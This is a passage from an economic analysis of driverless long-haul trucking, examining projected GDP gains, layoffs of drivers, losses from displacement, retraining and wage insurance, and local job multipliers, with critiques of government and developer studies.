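| In-house labour | 0.67% | 3.8% | 0.03% |
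| In-house capital | 0.44% | 2.9% | 0.01% |
| Total | | | 0.23% |

This efficiency gain is very close to the quick estimate. Most of the remaining 0.17% comes from a larger stock of trucks, machines and buildings across the economy, which somebody has to pay for.

Some of the studies' assumptions look generous. The 45% equipment saving comes from a McKinsey estimate of how much the total cost of owning a truck would fall. That total normally includes the driver's wages, so the studies may count part of the labour saving twice. They also leave out the local drivers who would work at transfer hubs.

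The largest discrepancy is the price of the technology. In the model, carriers pay at most $100,000 for the technology on each new truck, while Aurora's planned subscription of 85 cents a mile would cost $170,000 a year for a truck that drives 200,000 miles. Some of that would be profit for Aurora, which would still count as US output. The rest would pay for remote staff, maintenance and other real costs that reduce the national gain.

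### California's small gain in jobs

Waschik found that fast adoption would create 45,475 jobs nationally, an increase of 0.023%. This figure is larger than the yearly average in the table, and Waschik does not reconcile the two. California would gain 2,394 jobs, an increase of 0.010%, and its GDP would rise by 0.35%, slightly more than national GDP.

The model takes the national change in each industry and divides it among the states, rather than simulating each state separately. A state does well if it has many jobs in industries that grow nationally, or if it sells a lot to other states that do well. Local services such as shops then grow or shrink with the state's other industries.

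This method assumes that driverless trucks would not make production cheaper in one state relative to another. But they are spreading first in the South, and snow may keep them out of other states for years, so firms in Texas could have cheaper freight long before firms in Nebraska. We can also learn little from a statewide total about the towns where drivers live.

### Why does the model predict so few layoffs?

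Waschik and colleagues conclude that layoffs should not be a significant concern. Meera Joshi, then acting head of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, was more worried, saying automation would have "extremely real and broad impacts" on the workforce, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*.

The study's reassuring result depends heavily on its occupational exit rate, the share of drivers who leave the occupation altogether in a year, which the researchers set at 10.5%. If carriers need 600,000 long-haul drivers one year and 560,000 the next, 63,000 leave anyway, so carriers still have to hire 23,000. Layoffs begin only when the number of drivers needed falls by more than 10.5% in a year.

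That rarely happens in the model because adoption is gradual. Even on the fast path, carriers convert at most 8.6% of the long-haul fleet in a year.

Carriers would lay off many more drivers if the driverless fleet doubled every year. A fleet that started with 200 trucks at the end of 2026 would eventually go from 14% of long-haul miles to 50% in less than two years. Over that period, the number of long-haul drivers needed would fall from about 517,000 to 300,000. Around 96,000 drivers would leave on their own at the 10.5% rate, and carriers would lay off the other 120,000. This estimate ignores growth in freight.

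The exit rate could also fall if other employers stopped hiring, because it includes people who move to other occupations. With an exit rate of 5%, the same calculation gives about 170,000 layoffs. Waschik and colleagues tested slower economic growth, which raised the largest annual number of layoffs only from 11,300 to 12,300, but they kept the exit rate at 10.5%. They also assumed that automation would not affect self-employed drivers.

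Another important assumption is that laid-off drivers can move to other jobs. The researchers calculated that about 134,000 short-haul drivers leave the occupation each year, 12 times the largest number of long-haul layoffs in their model, and inferred that laid-off drivers could take those jobs. If 120,000 drivers were laid off in under two years, they would need nearly 40% of all such openings at today's employment levels. They would have to compete with other applicants, and many of the jobs would be far from their homes.

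Finally, the model assumes something close to full employment. The number of people who want to work is fixed, and wages adjust until they have jobs. Investment in driverless trucks raises the demand for workers, so employment rises slightly at first, but wages then rise and employment drifts back towards its original level. Because of this assumption, the model cannot show a permanent loss of jobs. It also has a single labour market, in which a trucker can replace any other worker.

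If these assumptions are wrong, the national gain shrinks but probably doesn't disappear. If all 120,000 laid-off drivers were out of work for a year, they would lose about $7 billion in pay at the median wage, compared with a national gain of $36 billion to $48 billion a year from automating a quarter of trucking. The loss could be much larger in a recession, when drivers would stay unemployed longer and their lower spending could put other people out of work.

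The model also relies on dated information about trucking. In the conference presentation *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), the department noted that its understanding of the technology was five to six years old.

Developers promise more than the model supports. Aurora's *Autonomous Trucking to Put $9 Billion Back in U.S. Consumers’ Pockets* (2026) says, "If someone drives a truck today, they can retire as a driver." That is plausible for most local drivers and anyone close to retirement. But a 45-year-old long-haul driver will not turn 65 until about 2046, a decade after driverless trucks could be driving half of long-haul miles.

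### Aurora's $70 billion

The same press release announces the Steer Group study, which Aurora commissioned. The study projects that driverless trucking will account for up to $70 billion of US GDP by 2035. FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds* describes the scenario behind this figure as accelerated deployment.

In that scenario, 170,000 driverless trucks cover 33 billion miles a year, according to Cannon. The fleet would have to grow by about 112% a year to reach that size from 200 trucks at the end of 2026.

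The $70 billion probably measures gross activity. Spread over 33 billion miles, it comes to $2.12 a mile, close to what Aurora plans to charge for hauling a load. Human drivers would otherwise haul most of that freight, so the economy would not be $70 billion larger. The study puts the cost saving at 15% to 25%, which implies a net gain of 35 to 58 cents a mile, or $12 billion to $19 billion a year. That is about 0.05% of GDP.

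Forecasts of market size have the same problem. Goldman Sachs expects the global market for autonomous trucking to be worth $560 billion in 2035, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). It also expects driverless trucks to become cheaper per mile than human-driven ones in 2028. That forecast is more relevant, because there are no cost savings to pass on before then. The developer Bot Auto says it has already reached that point on one route, from Houston to Dallas.

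Steer also projects $9.4 billion a year in safety benefits, including up to 490 fewer deaths. These benefits would be valuable even though GDP mostly doesn't count them, but the estimate looks too high. At today's rate of about one death per 60 million truck miles, human-driven trucks would be involved in about 550 deaths over 33 billion miles. To save 490 lives, driverless trucks would have to prevent almost 90% of those deaths, including many in crashes that other motorists cause. Waschik and colleagues counted only crashes involving a single truck and estimated that automating the entire long-haul fleet would have saved 155 lives in 2017.

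The projected fuel saving of $5.7 billion also looks optimistic. It comes to 17 cents a mile, or roughly 30% of the fuel bill for a truck that gets seven miles to the gallon with diesel at $4. The government study assumed a saving of about 5%.

### Who would receive the gain?

At first, most of the gain would probably go to technology companies. At its planned prices, Aurora would take more than 85 cents of every dollar a carrier saved on drivers. The carrier would keep the rest, plus whatever it saved by running the truck longer hours. Aurora would have to pay for research, equipment and support staff out of its share.

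Carriers that adopt driverless trucks early could keep their part of the saving for a while. As long as human-driven trucks haul most of the freight, the cost of running them will largely determine the market rate, and a carrier with lower costs has little reason to charge much less. Once driverless trucks are common on a route, carriers will have to compete on price, and shippers will receive most of the carriers' saving. Owner-operators on that route will have to accept lower rates or find other work.

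How much of the savings reaches shippers in the long run depends mainly on competition between developers. A dominant developer could keep its price just below the cost of a driver, and raise it when drivers' pay went up. If several developers offered equally good systems, they would have to cut their prices towards their own costs. If the price fell from 85 cents a mile to 40, for example, carriers would save another 45 cents a mile and eventually pass it on to their customers. High development costs and slow route approval favour a small number of developers, so strong competition isn't guaranteed.

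Shippers would pass on part of their saving to consumers, especially in competitive businesses such as groceries. Steer projects that households will gain $9 billion a year in purchasing power by 2035, or only about $67 per household. That gain is about half to three quarters of the cost saving its other figures imply.

Railways would lose business to cheaper trucking. Rail customers would still gain from lower freight rates, but some of trucking's growth would come at the expense of railway workers and shareholders.

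## What happens to drivers who lose their jobs?

Studies of other displaced workers suggest that a laid-off driver would lose about $80,000 in earnings over the rest of a career, and perhaps twice that in a recession. The number of drivers laid off depends mainly on how fast driverless trucks spread. About 10% of heavy truck drivers leave the occupation every year. Carriers can cut jobs at up to that rate by not replacing those who leave, but faster cuts mean layoffs.

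### One driver in ten leaves each year

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 237,600 openings a year for heavy truck drivers between 2024 and 2034. Only about 8,900 of these would be new jobs, and the other 228,700 would come from drivers leaving the occupation. That is a yearly exit rate of 10.2%, based on the 2,235,100 jobs in 2024. The Bureau reports 10.0% because it uses the average of 2024 and projected 2034 employment.

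Each year 4.4% of truck drivers stop working altogether, for example to retire, and 5.6% move to another occupation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together that is 10.0%, slightly below the 10.6% rate for all occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same rate to all occupations that its household survey groups together, so the 10.0% figure for heavy truck drivers also covers van drivers and people who deliver takeout food. Long-haul drivers, who may be away from home for weeks, could well leave at a higher rate.

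Turnover at a single carrier is much higher than the exit rate because most drivers who quit go to another carrier. A for-hire carrier that loses half of its drivers every year could halve its workforce in a year by not replacing them, without laying anyone off. If every carrier stopped hiring, the drivers who usually switch would have no other carrier to join, and most would presumably stay.

### Fewer hires or more layoffs?

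The table starts with 600,000 long-haul drivers and shows what happens in the first year if the number of jobs falls by 5%, 10% or 25%. One column uses the normal exit rate. The next uses 4.4%, the share of drivers who stop working altogether, on the assumption that no driver can find work in another occupation.

| Annual fall in jobs | Jobs cut in the first year | Normal exits (10%) | No moves to other occupations (4.4%) | Years until half the jobs are gone |
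|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30,000 | 30,000 new drivers hired | 3,600 laid off | 13.5 |
| 10% | 60,000 | No hiring and no layoffs | 33,600 laid off | 6.6 |
| 25% | 150,000 | 90,000 laid off | 123,600 laid off | 2.4 |

If long-haul trucking jobs fell by 5% a year, 40% would be gone in ten years, but companies would still hire drivers every year. The people who lost out would mostly be those who would otherwise have become drivers. That loss matters too, because trucking is a common fallback. People without a job are the largest group entering the occupation, according to research by Phares and Balthrop cited in *End of the Road?* (Salman 2025), a study of how drivers respond to the threat of automation.

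If the driverless fleet doubled every year, long-haul jobs would fall by about 26% a year while driverless trucks went from 14% to half of long-haul miles. That would be far outside recent experience. During 2025, which FreightWaves' *Job growth in truck transportation remains muted* called "brutal", for-hire trucking jobs fell by 1.7%, from 1,493,100 to 1,467,200.

The exit rate would probably change during such a fall. More than half of the drivers who leave go to other occupations, which they can do only if other employers are hiring. Employers are hiring at the moment, and unemployment among transport workers was 4.7% in August 2026, close to the national rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. In a recession, a driver who would have left for a warehouse or a building site might keep driving, and the carrier would have to lay somebody off to shrink. Early retirement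 could raise the exit rate, since nearly three in ten truck and delivery drivers are 55 or older, and some of them might retire sooner if they saw layoffs coming.

In its official projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. The roughly 240,000 annual openings that developers cite to show that drivers have little to fear therefore depend on the assumption of gradual change.

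Even a slow national decline would bring some layoffs, because the jobs that disappear are not always the ones people are leaving. A carrier that automates its run from Dallas to Houston may lay off 30 drivers while one in Ohio is advertising for 30, and the Texas drivers may not be willing to move.

### What a lost job costs

The classic study of displaced workers is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan. They used Pennsylvania wage records from the 1970s and 1980s to follow people who had been with an employer for at least six years and then left during a mass layoff. They compared these workers' earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs. Several years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Losses were large even for those who found work at a similar firm.

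For a driver on the median wage of $58,640, a 25% loss would be nearly $14,700 a year. Many long-haul drivers would probably lose less, at least if they could keep driving trucks. The Pennsylvania workers had built up seniority, while truckload drivers change employers often and have little to lose. Less-than-truckload and parcel drivers, many of whom have union jobs, are more like the Pennsylvania workers.

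When driverless trucks take over routes, drivers' licences and experience lose value everywhere, whereas after an ordinary layoff, such as when a carrier goes bankrupt, they are still worth as much to other carriers as before. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the drop in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers whose skills no longer fit the new jobs in their old occupation tend to move to occupations that still use those skills but pay less.

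The timing of a layoff matters about as much as the kind of job. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter studied men who had held their jobs for at least three years before losing them in mass layoffs. These men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the next two decades if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For the median driver, those losses would be about $82,000 and $164,000.

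Most driver layoffs may well come during freight slumps, which are a worse time to lose a job than a boom. While freight is booming, a carrier that adds driverless trucks can still keep its drivers busy. When freight slows, it has to park some trucks, and it saves wages by parking the ones with drivers.

Job loss can also damage health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later.

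There is much less evidence on where laid-off truck drivers go, but the jobs that new drivers come from give a hint. Phares and Balthrop found that, apart from people without a job, many new drivers came from other transport and material-moving work, construction, and mining or oil extraction. A good number of former drivers probably go back to those kinds of work.

The table shows official projections of openings in the jobs most like truck driving, along with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 pay figures. The median heavy truck driver earned $57,440 that year.

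| Occupation | Openings a year, 2024–34 | Median pay, 2024 | Compared with heavy truck drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and material movers | 991,400 | $37,680 | –34% |
| Delivery and sales drivers | 171,500 | $42,770 | –26% |
| Bus drivers | 81,900 | $48,370 | –16% |
| Ship and boat crews | 9,500 | $66,490 | +16% |
| Railway workers | 7,700 | $75,680 | +32% |

A driver who needs work quickly can almost certainly find it, but at a lower wage. The two occupations that pay more together have about 17,000 openings a year, and drivers would compete with other applicants for them. Robotaxis and driverless vans could eventually reduce the number of bus and delivery jobs as well.

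### Up to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years

*Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed attempt to add up these losses. Groshen had previously run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The team prepared the study for Securing America's Future Energy, a group that wants the country to use less oil and supports autonomous vehicles.

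The researchers set out separate adoption paths for automated cars and trucks, then calculated how many driving jobs each combination would eliminate. After subtracting people who would have left anyway, they used data on earlier displaced workers to estimate how many of the rest would be unemployed, how many would stop looking for work, and how much they would all lose in earnings.

In these simulations, autonomous vehicles eliminate between 1.3 million and 2.3 million jobs over 30 years. The losses become large only after 2030 and peak in the 2040s at about 100,000 jobs a year. At that peak, the national unemployment rate is about 0.1 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, or roughly 170,000 people in today's labour force. Labour force participation is also about 0.1 points lower, because some people have stopped looking for work. Both effects last for several years.

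The average laid-off worker loses about $80,000 over a lifetime. The loss is smaller than it might be because drivers have, on average, only about 16 working years left. The total loss is around $180 billion, which at $80,000 each implies 2.25 million laid-off workers, so this total evidently applies to the scenario with the fastest job losses.

Those effects are small nationally, but Groshen and colleagues expect them to be stronger in hard-hit communities and during a recession. They note that the estimates are too low in one respect, because the simulations leave out the further jobs lost when unemployed drivers spend less. They add that the estimates would be too high if the vehicles spread more slowly than assumed, if they still needed a driver for part of the trip, or if employers retrained the drivers they no longer needed.

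Groshen and colleagues expected little disruption before 2030, which still looks right for trucks, but the pace afterwards could be faster than they assumed. If the driverless truck fleet doubled every year, the 120,000 layoffs of long-haul drivers in the mid-2030s would come at a rate of about 65,000 a year. That is nearly two thirds of the simulated peak, about a decade earlier and from long-haul driving alone. If robotaxis and driverless vans were also spreading quickly, total job losses could easily exceed 100,000 a year.

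Groshen and colleagues also count 7.7 million people in jobs that would change without disappearing, such as visiting nurses and building contractors who drive between clients. Few of them would need much help. A nurse who no longer has to drive can write up notes on the way to the next patient.

### Are people already avoiding the job?

Some people may be turning away from truck driving before automation has put many drivers out of work. Salman, an economist at the University of Washington, looked for this reaction in places with more exposure to Waymo's robotaxis. Seeing a robotaxi drive itself, or hearing about it from a friend, could change how long a person expects truck driving jobs to last.

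A job's value today is its annual pay divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance that the job disappears. With an interest rate of 5% and no risk, truck driving at $58,640 a year is worth about $1.17 million, and delivery work at $43,950 is worth $879,000. If people think there is a 3% chance each year that truck driving will end, its value drops to $733,000. A newcomer would then choose delivery work, but an experienced driver would switch only if retraining, moving and lost seniority cost less than $146,000 in total. Young people should therefore react first, many of them by never becoming drivers. The formula exaggerates the dollar amounts because it assumes that people work forever and earn nothing after displacement.

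Salman first examined California, where state records show how many licences of each type are active in every zip code. After Waymo arrived in a zip code, the share of licences that were Class A, the commercial licence for tractor-trailers, fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage points compared with other zip codes in the same county. That is a large drop, since the state average was only 2.8%. But Waymo may not have caused it, because the company chose where to operate and truck drivers may have been leaving those neighbourhoods for other reasons, such as rising rents.

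The second test avoids that problem by using New York State, where Waymo was not operating. It relies on a Facebook index of how likely people in any two places are to be friends. For each New York zip code, Salman calculated what share of its friendship links went to zip codes with Waymo service. If 2% of a zip code's links went to Waymo areas in Phoenix and San Francisco, its exposure was 0.02. Exposure rose as Waymo expanded, more in some zip codes than in others.

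The study then compared these changes with 211,147 Class A licences issued between 2015 and 2023. It measured exposure in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely exposure varied.

| Outcome | Change for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Class A share of New York licences | –0.23 points, or 9% of the average |
| The same, drivers aged 42 or younger | –0.41 points |
| Class B share (buses and single-unit trucks) | No clear change |
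| Truck and delivery drivers' share of the workforce, national survey | –0.03 points, or 1.2% of the average |
| Drivers' usual hours, national survey | About 12 minutes more a week |
| Drivers' real earnings, national survey | About 2.6% higher |
| Drivers with a mortgage, national survey | Slightly fewer, a weak result |

Salman applies the 9% to the country's two million employed drivers and estimates a loss of about 180,000. That is probably much too high, because the New York figures count licences issued in a year, including renewals, while the two million counts everyone doing the job. The national survey measures employment directly, and its 1.2% would mean a loss of about 24,000 drivers. That may be too low, since the survey also includes delivery drivers and ends in 2021, soon after Waymo's San Francisco launch. Neither estimate measures the total national loss, because both come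 from comparing more exposed places with less exposed ones.

### Does fear explain the pattern?

Several results fit the idea that people fear losing the job. The response was stronger among younger people, who have more working years to lose. It appeared for tractor-trailer drivers but not for bus and local truck drivers, whose work is harder to automate. Salman also repeated the New York analysis using places without Waymo that resembled the real Waymo areas in age, education, income and density. Having friends in those places made no clear difference.

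There is some evidence of anxiety. After the San Francisco launch, more exposed households headed by a man in a driving-related job spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco, 15% above the average. Their total spending did not clearly change, and households in other occupations showed no increase in alcohol and tobacco spending. But people drink and smoke for many reasons, and about half of the people in this "driving-related" group were factory workers and others who didn't drive for a living.

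The biggest weakness is that Salman never measured what drivers believed. Neighbourhoods where people have many friends in San Francisco also differ in other ways, and in the New York data they had more graduates and higher earnings. A pandemic and then a freight boom came just as Waymo was expanding, and the boom may have drawn more new drivers from neighbourhoods with fewer graduates. Salman partly addressed these problems by comparing zip codes within the same county and adjusting for education and income, but neighbourhoods with more ties to San Francisco may still have been changing in ways the data don't record.

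Salman suggests that worried drivers work longer hours to build up savings, or want higher pay for doing a risky job. A simpler explanation is that when an area has fewer drivers, for any reason, those who remain have more loads to haul and can ask for more money. The mortgage result would be the best evidence of financial caution, but it is significant only at the 10% level, a low bar when a study tests several outcomes.

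Fear of automation probably deters some new drivers, particularly young ones, but far fewer than the freight cycle does. The number of employed heavy truck drivers grew by 23% between 2015 and 2025, despite frequent headlines about driverless trucks.

If more young people did stay away from trucking, there would be fewer drivers to lay off later, but carriers would have to offer higher wages sooner as they competed for the remaining drivers. Salman points out that this could speed up automation by giving carriers another reason to buy driverless trucks. A false alarm could also do harm, since someone who turned down truck driving in 2017 because of a forecast for 2022 gave up years of fairly good pay.

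### Unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance

The country could afford to compensate displaced drivers. If 120,000 of them each lost between $82,000 and $164,000, the total would be roughly $10 billion to $20 billion. Automating a quarter of trucking would gain the country $36 billion to $48 billion a year. But existing programmes would replace only a small part of what drivers lost.

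**Unemployment insurance** is the only one of these programmes that most employed drivers could count on. It typically replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a limit, for up to 26 weeks. At that rate, the median driver would receive about $14,700 over 26 weeks, but many states' limits would reduce this. Arkansas, the state that depends most on truck driving, cut its maximum to 12 weeks in 2024.

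Unemployment insurance helps drivers keep up their spending after they lose a job and gives them time to look for a decent new one. Gruber (1997), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, found that people cut their spending on food by about 7% when they became unemployed and estimated that they would have cut it by 22% without benefits. But benefits stop when a driver returns to work, and most of the $82,000 loss comes from years of lower pay after that.

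Retraining is the usual proposal for those later years, and its record is mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reports on a large federal experiment that randomly assigned jobseekers to different levels of help. One-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but access to money for training brought no measurable gain within 30 months.

That may have been too short a time to judge. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a more generous programme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials who reviewed applications were stricter than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by luck. Those who received training earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who didn't. They gave up income while they studied, and the annual gain had faded away by the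 end of the decade.

A gain of $50,000 would cover more than half of a typical driver's loss. But the average driver is in their mid-forties, and a long course makes less sense for someone close to retirement. Truck driving is one of the most popular courses that federal training money pays for, so in a fast transition that money could prepare people for a job that was disappearing.

**Wage insurance** deals with lower pay more directly, by topping up the wages of people who take a worse-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A driver who went from a job paying $58,640 to a delivery job paying $43,950 would have received about $7,300 in the first year and reached the limit early in the second.

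Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They also paid more tax and drew fewer benefits, so the programme probably paid for itself. Wage insurance therefore looks like the best value of the three, though it may work less well when offered to tens of thousands of drivers competing for the same local jobs than when offered to a few workers.

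Drivers displaced by automation could not have used the scheme because it covered only jobs lost to trade. It also stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. A version for drivers would need to cover jobs lost to automation and have a lower minimum age, since about half of all truck and delivery drivers are under 46.

Owner-operators would get even less. Unemployment insurance normally excludes the self-employed, because no employer pays contributions for them. Congress made an exception during the pandemic and let it expire in 2021.

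Extending the usual programmes to owner-operators would not be simple, because these drivers have no layoff date. As freight rates fell, they would earn less each month while making the same truck payments. Their tax returns could show the fall in income, but it would be hard to tell from the returns whether automation, a freight slump or a bad year had caused it. Many would also lose money on their trucks if others were selling at the same time. Buying back trucks or refinancing the loans might help them more than a weekly benefit.

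## What would fast displacement do to a regional economy?

If a small region lost most of its truck driving jobs within two years, it could fall into recession, though few regions depend on driving heavily enough for that. If a county where 4% of workers drive trucks lost 60% of those jobs, it would probably lose 3% to 4% of all its jobs, because shops and suppliers would lose business too. The whole country lost about 2% of its jobs in the downturn that began in 2001 and about 6% in the one that began in 2007. If the same driving jobs disappeared over ten years, ordinary growth would make up for most of the loss.

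### From lost pay to lower tax receipts

Suppose a county has 50,000 jobs, and 2,000 of them (4%) are in heavy truck driving. That share is three times the national one and nearly as high as in Sioux City or Laredo. Suppose also that driverless trucks take over the work of 1,200 of these drivers. This is a severe case, since even fast adoption would replace only about half of long-haul driving by the end of 2036 and little local driving. It fits a place where almost every truck driver does long-haul work.

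At the median wage, the 1,200 drivers earned about $70 million a year. Unemployment benefits replace some of that for a few months, and then the drivers' families have to cut back. If 40 cents of each dollar of pay went to local shops, restaurants and garages, and those businesses need one worker for every $100,000 of sales, the county loses another 280 jobs. The people who held those jobs also spend less, which eliminates about 40 more. Together with the 1,200 driving jobs, that makes about 1,520 jobs lost, counting only the effects of lower household spending.

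Truck stops, often in other counties, lose customers too. If a truck stop that employs 60 people closes in a town with 1,500 jobs, the town loses 4% of its jobs at once.

House prices usually weaken more slowly, as some families sell and fewer newcomers buy. In *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, Kraynak (2025) found that when power stations began to burn less coal, fewer people moved to US coal regions, and home values and public spending on education fell there. Kraynak estimates that an $8.03 billion fall in the value of coal production between 2007 and 2017 cost residents about $0.85 billion.

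Sales tax receipts fall as soon as people spend less, while property tax receipts fall only after officials revalue homes. Local governments generally have to balance their budgets, so they cut services or raise tax rates just as residents have less money. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that Chinese import competition reduced both local tax revenue and public services, and notes that this may make a place less attractive to businesses.

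Some people then move away, though perhaps fewer than expected. In *A Shock by Any Other Name?*, Bassler, Rinz and colleagues (2026) used tax records to follow moves between local labour markets. When local demand for workers rose, arrivals rose by about 5% and departures fell by nearly 3%. If a fall in demand has the opposite effect, the drop in arrivals would reduce a region's population more than the rise in departures.

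The people who stay compete for fewer jobs, which holds down wages. Cheap labour and land may attract a new employer, such as a warehouse or a food processor. This can take many years, and the new employer may not want to hire former truck drivers.

### How many other jobs disappear?

In the calculation above, the county loses nearly 1.3 jobs in total for each driving job lost. This ratio is the local multiplier. Real multipliers also include the effects on a firm's suppliers and on local wages and rents.

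Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, estimated local job multipliers from detailed employment data. They used national trends to predict how demand for each area's industries would change, then measured how much total local employment responded. The long-run multiplier was 1.3 to 1.8 for commuting zones, which are groups of counties that people commute within. It was 1.9 to 2.0 for states, which contain more of the suppliers, and only 0.9 to 1.2 for single counties.

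If the example county is its own labour market, multipliers of 1.3 to 1.8 give a loss of 1,560 to 2,160 jobs, or 3.1% to 4.3% of the total. If many residents work and shop across the county line, the county multipliers fit better. The county then loses 1,080 to 1,440 jobs, or 2.2% to 2.9%, and some of the other job losses occur in neighbouring counties.

Consultants often use higher multipliers, which come from input-output models that trace what businesses and workers buy from one another. These models commonly produce multipliers of 2.5 to 4 for a state. They leave out prices, so they don't account for the way a new plant pushes up local wages and rents, which discourages other employers.

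Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, show a typical multiplier rising from 1.4 at first to 1.9 after two years, as shops and suppliers expand. Higher costs then reduce it to 1.5 after five years. If job losses followed the same path in reverse, cheaper land and labour would bring back nearly half of the lost secondary jobs between the second and fifth years.

Evidence from coal mining suggests that regions can't count on that recovery. *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) compares 32 counties that relied heavily on coal with 139 counties without coal in the same four states. Each mining job created during the 1970s boom added 0.17 jobs in local services and similar businesses, while each one lost in the 1980s bust eliminated 0.35.

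Migration may explain the difference. Black and colleagues found that population responded much more strongly to the bust than to the boom, and a family that leaves takes all its spending with it. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so a declining area may not become much cheaper for new firms.

Losses were larger still in the coal bust of the 2010s. In *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures*, Nason, Scavette and Stephens (2026) estimate a multiplier of 1.6 after five years and 2.0 after ten. The damage kept growing instead of fading as local costs adjusted. The multiplier compares total job losses with all the coal jobs that affected counties had in 2011. Some of those coal jobs survived, so the loss per coal job that disappeared could be higher.

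The multiplier for truck drivers is probably lower than for coal miners, mainly because of pay. Coal jobs paid about twice as much as other local jobs in 2011, while the median truck driver earns 16% more than the median US worker. Trucking companies would also still buy tyres, fuel and repairs for driverless trucks, whereas a mine's purchases end when it closes. A range of 1.3 to 1.8 seems reasonable for drivers, though the coal evidence suggests the upper half is more likely in a region that is already declining.

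### Two years or ten?

The next table compares losing 1,200 driving jobs over two years with losing them over ten. It assumes that each year 10% of drivers leave the occupation and driving jobs fall by a constant percentage.

It also includes a gain from cheaper freight. Suppose 5,000 people work in the county's factories. A 15% saving on trucking would reduce the factories' costs by about 0.4%. If each 1% fall in costs brought 2% more output and jobs, the factories would add about 40 workers. Two years is too short for much of this to happen, so the gain appears only in the ten-year cases. In the last column, the county also has its own transfer hubs, with 40 local driving jobs for every 100 long-haul jobs lost.

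| | Two years | Ten years | Ten years, with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving jobs lost | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Drivers who leave anyway | 330 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| Drivers laid off | 870 | 0 | 0 |
| New driving jobs at hubs | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Factory jobs gained | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total job loss, with multipliers of 1.3 to 1.8 | 1,560–2,160 | 1,510–2,090 | 880–1,220 |
| Share of all jobs | 3.1%–4.3% | 3.0%–4.2% | 1.8%–2.4% |
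| Ordinary job growth at 3% a decade | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Drivers who retire or quit don't have to be laid off, but the county still loses their jobs and the pay that went with them. The total loss is therefore almost the same whether the displacement takes two years or ten.

A slower loss gives the rest of the economy more time to grow. Over ten years, the loss would cancel most or all of the growth the county could otherwise expect, and total employment would stay roughly flat. Over two years, the county would end up with 1,260 to 1,860 fewer jobs than it started with. The low point could be worse, since multipliers tend to peak after about two years.

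If other employers stopped hiring and only 4.4% of drivers left each year, carriers would lay off about 1,060 people in the two-year case and 600 in the ten-year one.

Cheaper freight hardly changes the result. The hubs matter much more. A county beside a large city might get them, while a remote one would probably get none.

### China, coal, robots and telephone switchboards

Several earlier shocks offer a check on these calculations. Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied competition from Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013), and Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied AT&T's city-by-city replacement of telephone operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. The table also includes the coal mine closures that Nason and colleagues studied.

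| Shock | Comparison | Local effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, 1990–2007 | 722 commuting zones with different exposure to imports | For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by 0.6 percentage points |
| Coal mine closures, 2011–16 | 81 Appalachian counties with net closures and 39 without | Jobs fell by 4% by 2016 and 6% by 2021 |
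| Industrial robots, 1990–2007 | 722 commuting zones with different exposure to robots | For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the employment rate fell by about 0.4 percentage points |
| Telephone switching, 1920–40 | Cities that switched at different times | The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, but later cohorts were as likely to have jobs |

The coal closures are the closest match in size. Employment at Appalachian coal mines fell by 57% between 2011 and 2016, and coal provided an average of 4.7% of jobs in the affected counties. Nason and colleagues found that total employment fell by 1.4% for each percentage point of a county's jobs that had been in coal. A county with 4% of its jobs in coal would have lost about 5.6% of its employment, more than the 3.1% to 4.3% in the trucking example. Miners' high pay probably explains much of the gap.

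Wages and salaries in the average affected county had fallen 8% by 2016 and 10% by 2021. Unemployment rose 0.9 percentage points and then seemed to ease. Nason and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shrinking labour force, so a falling unemployment rate may be a poor measure of whether a region has recovered.

Import competition had a different outcome. Autor and colleagues followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019, using employers' records linked to census data. After 2010, the places that imports had hit hardest more than regained the jobs they had lost, but former manufacturing workers mostly did not recover. Many ended up in lower-paid work or without a job.

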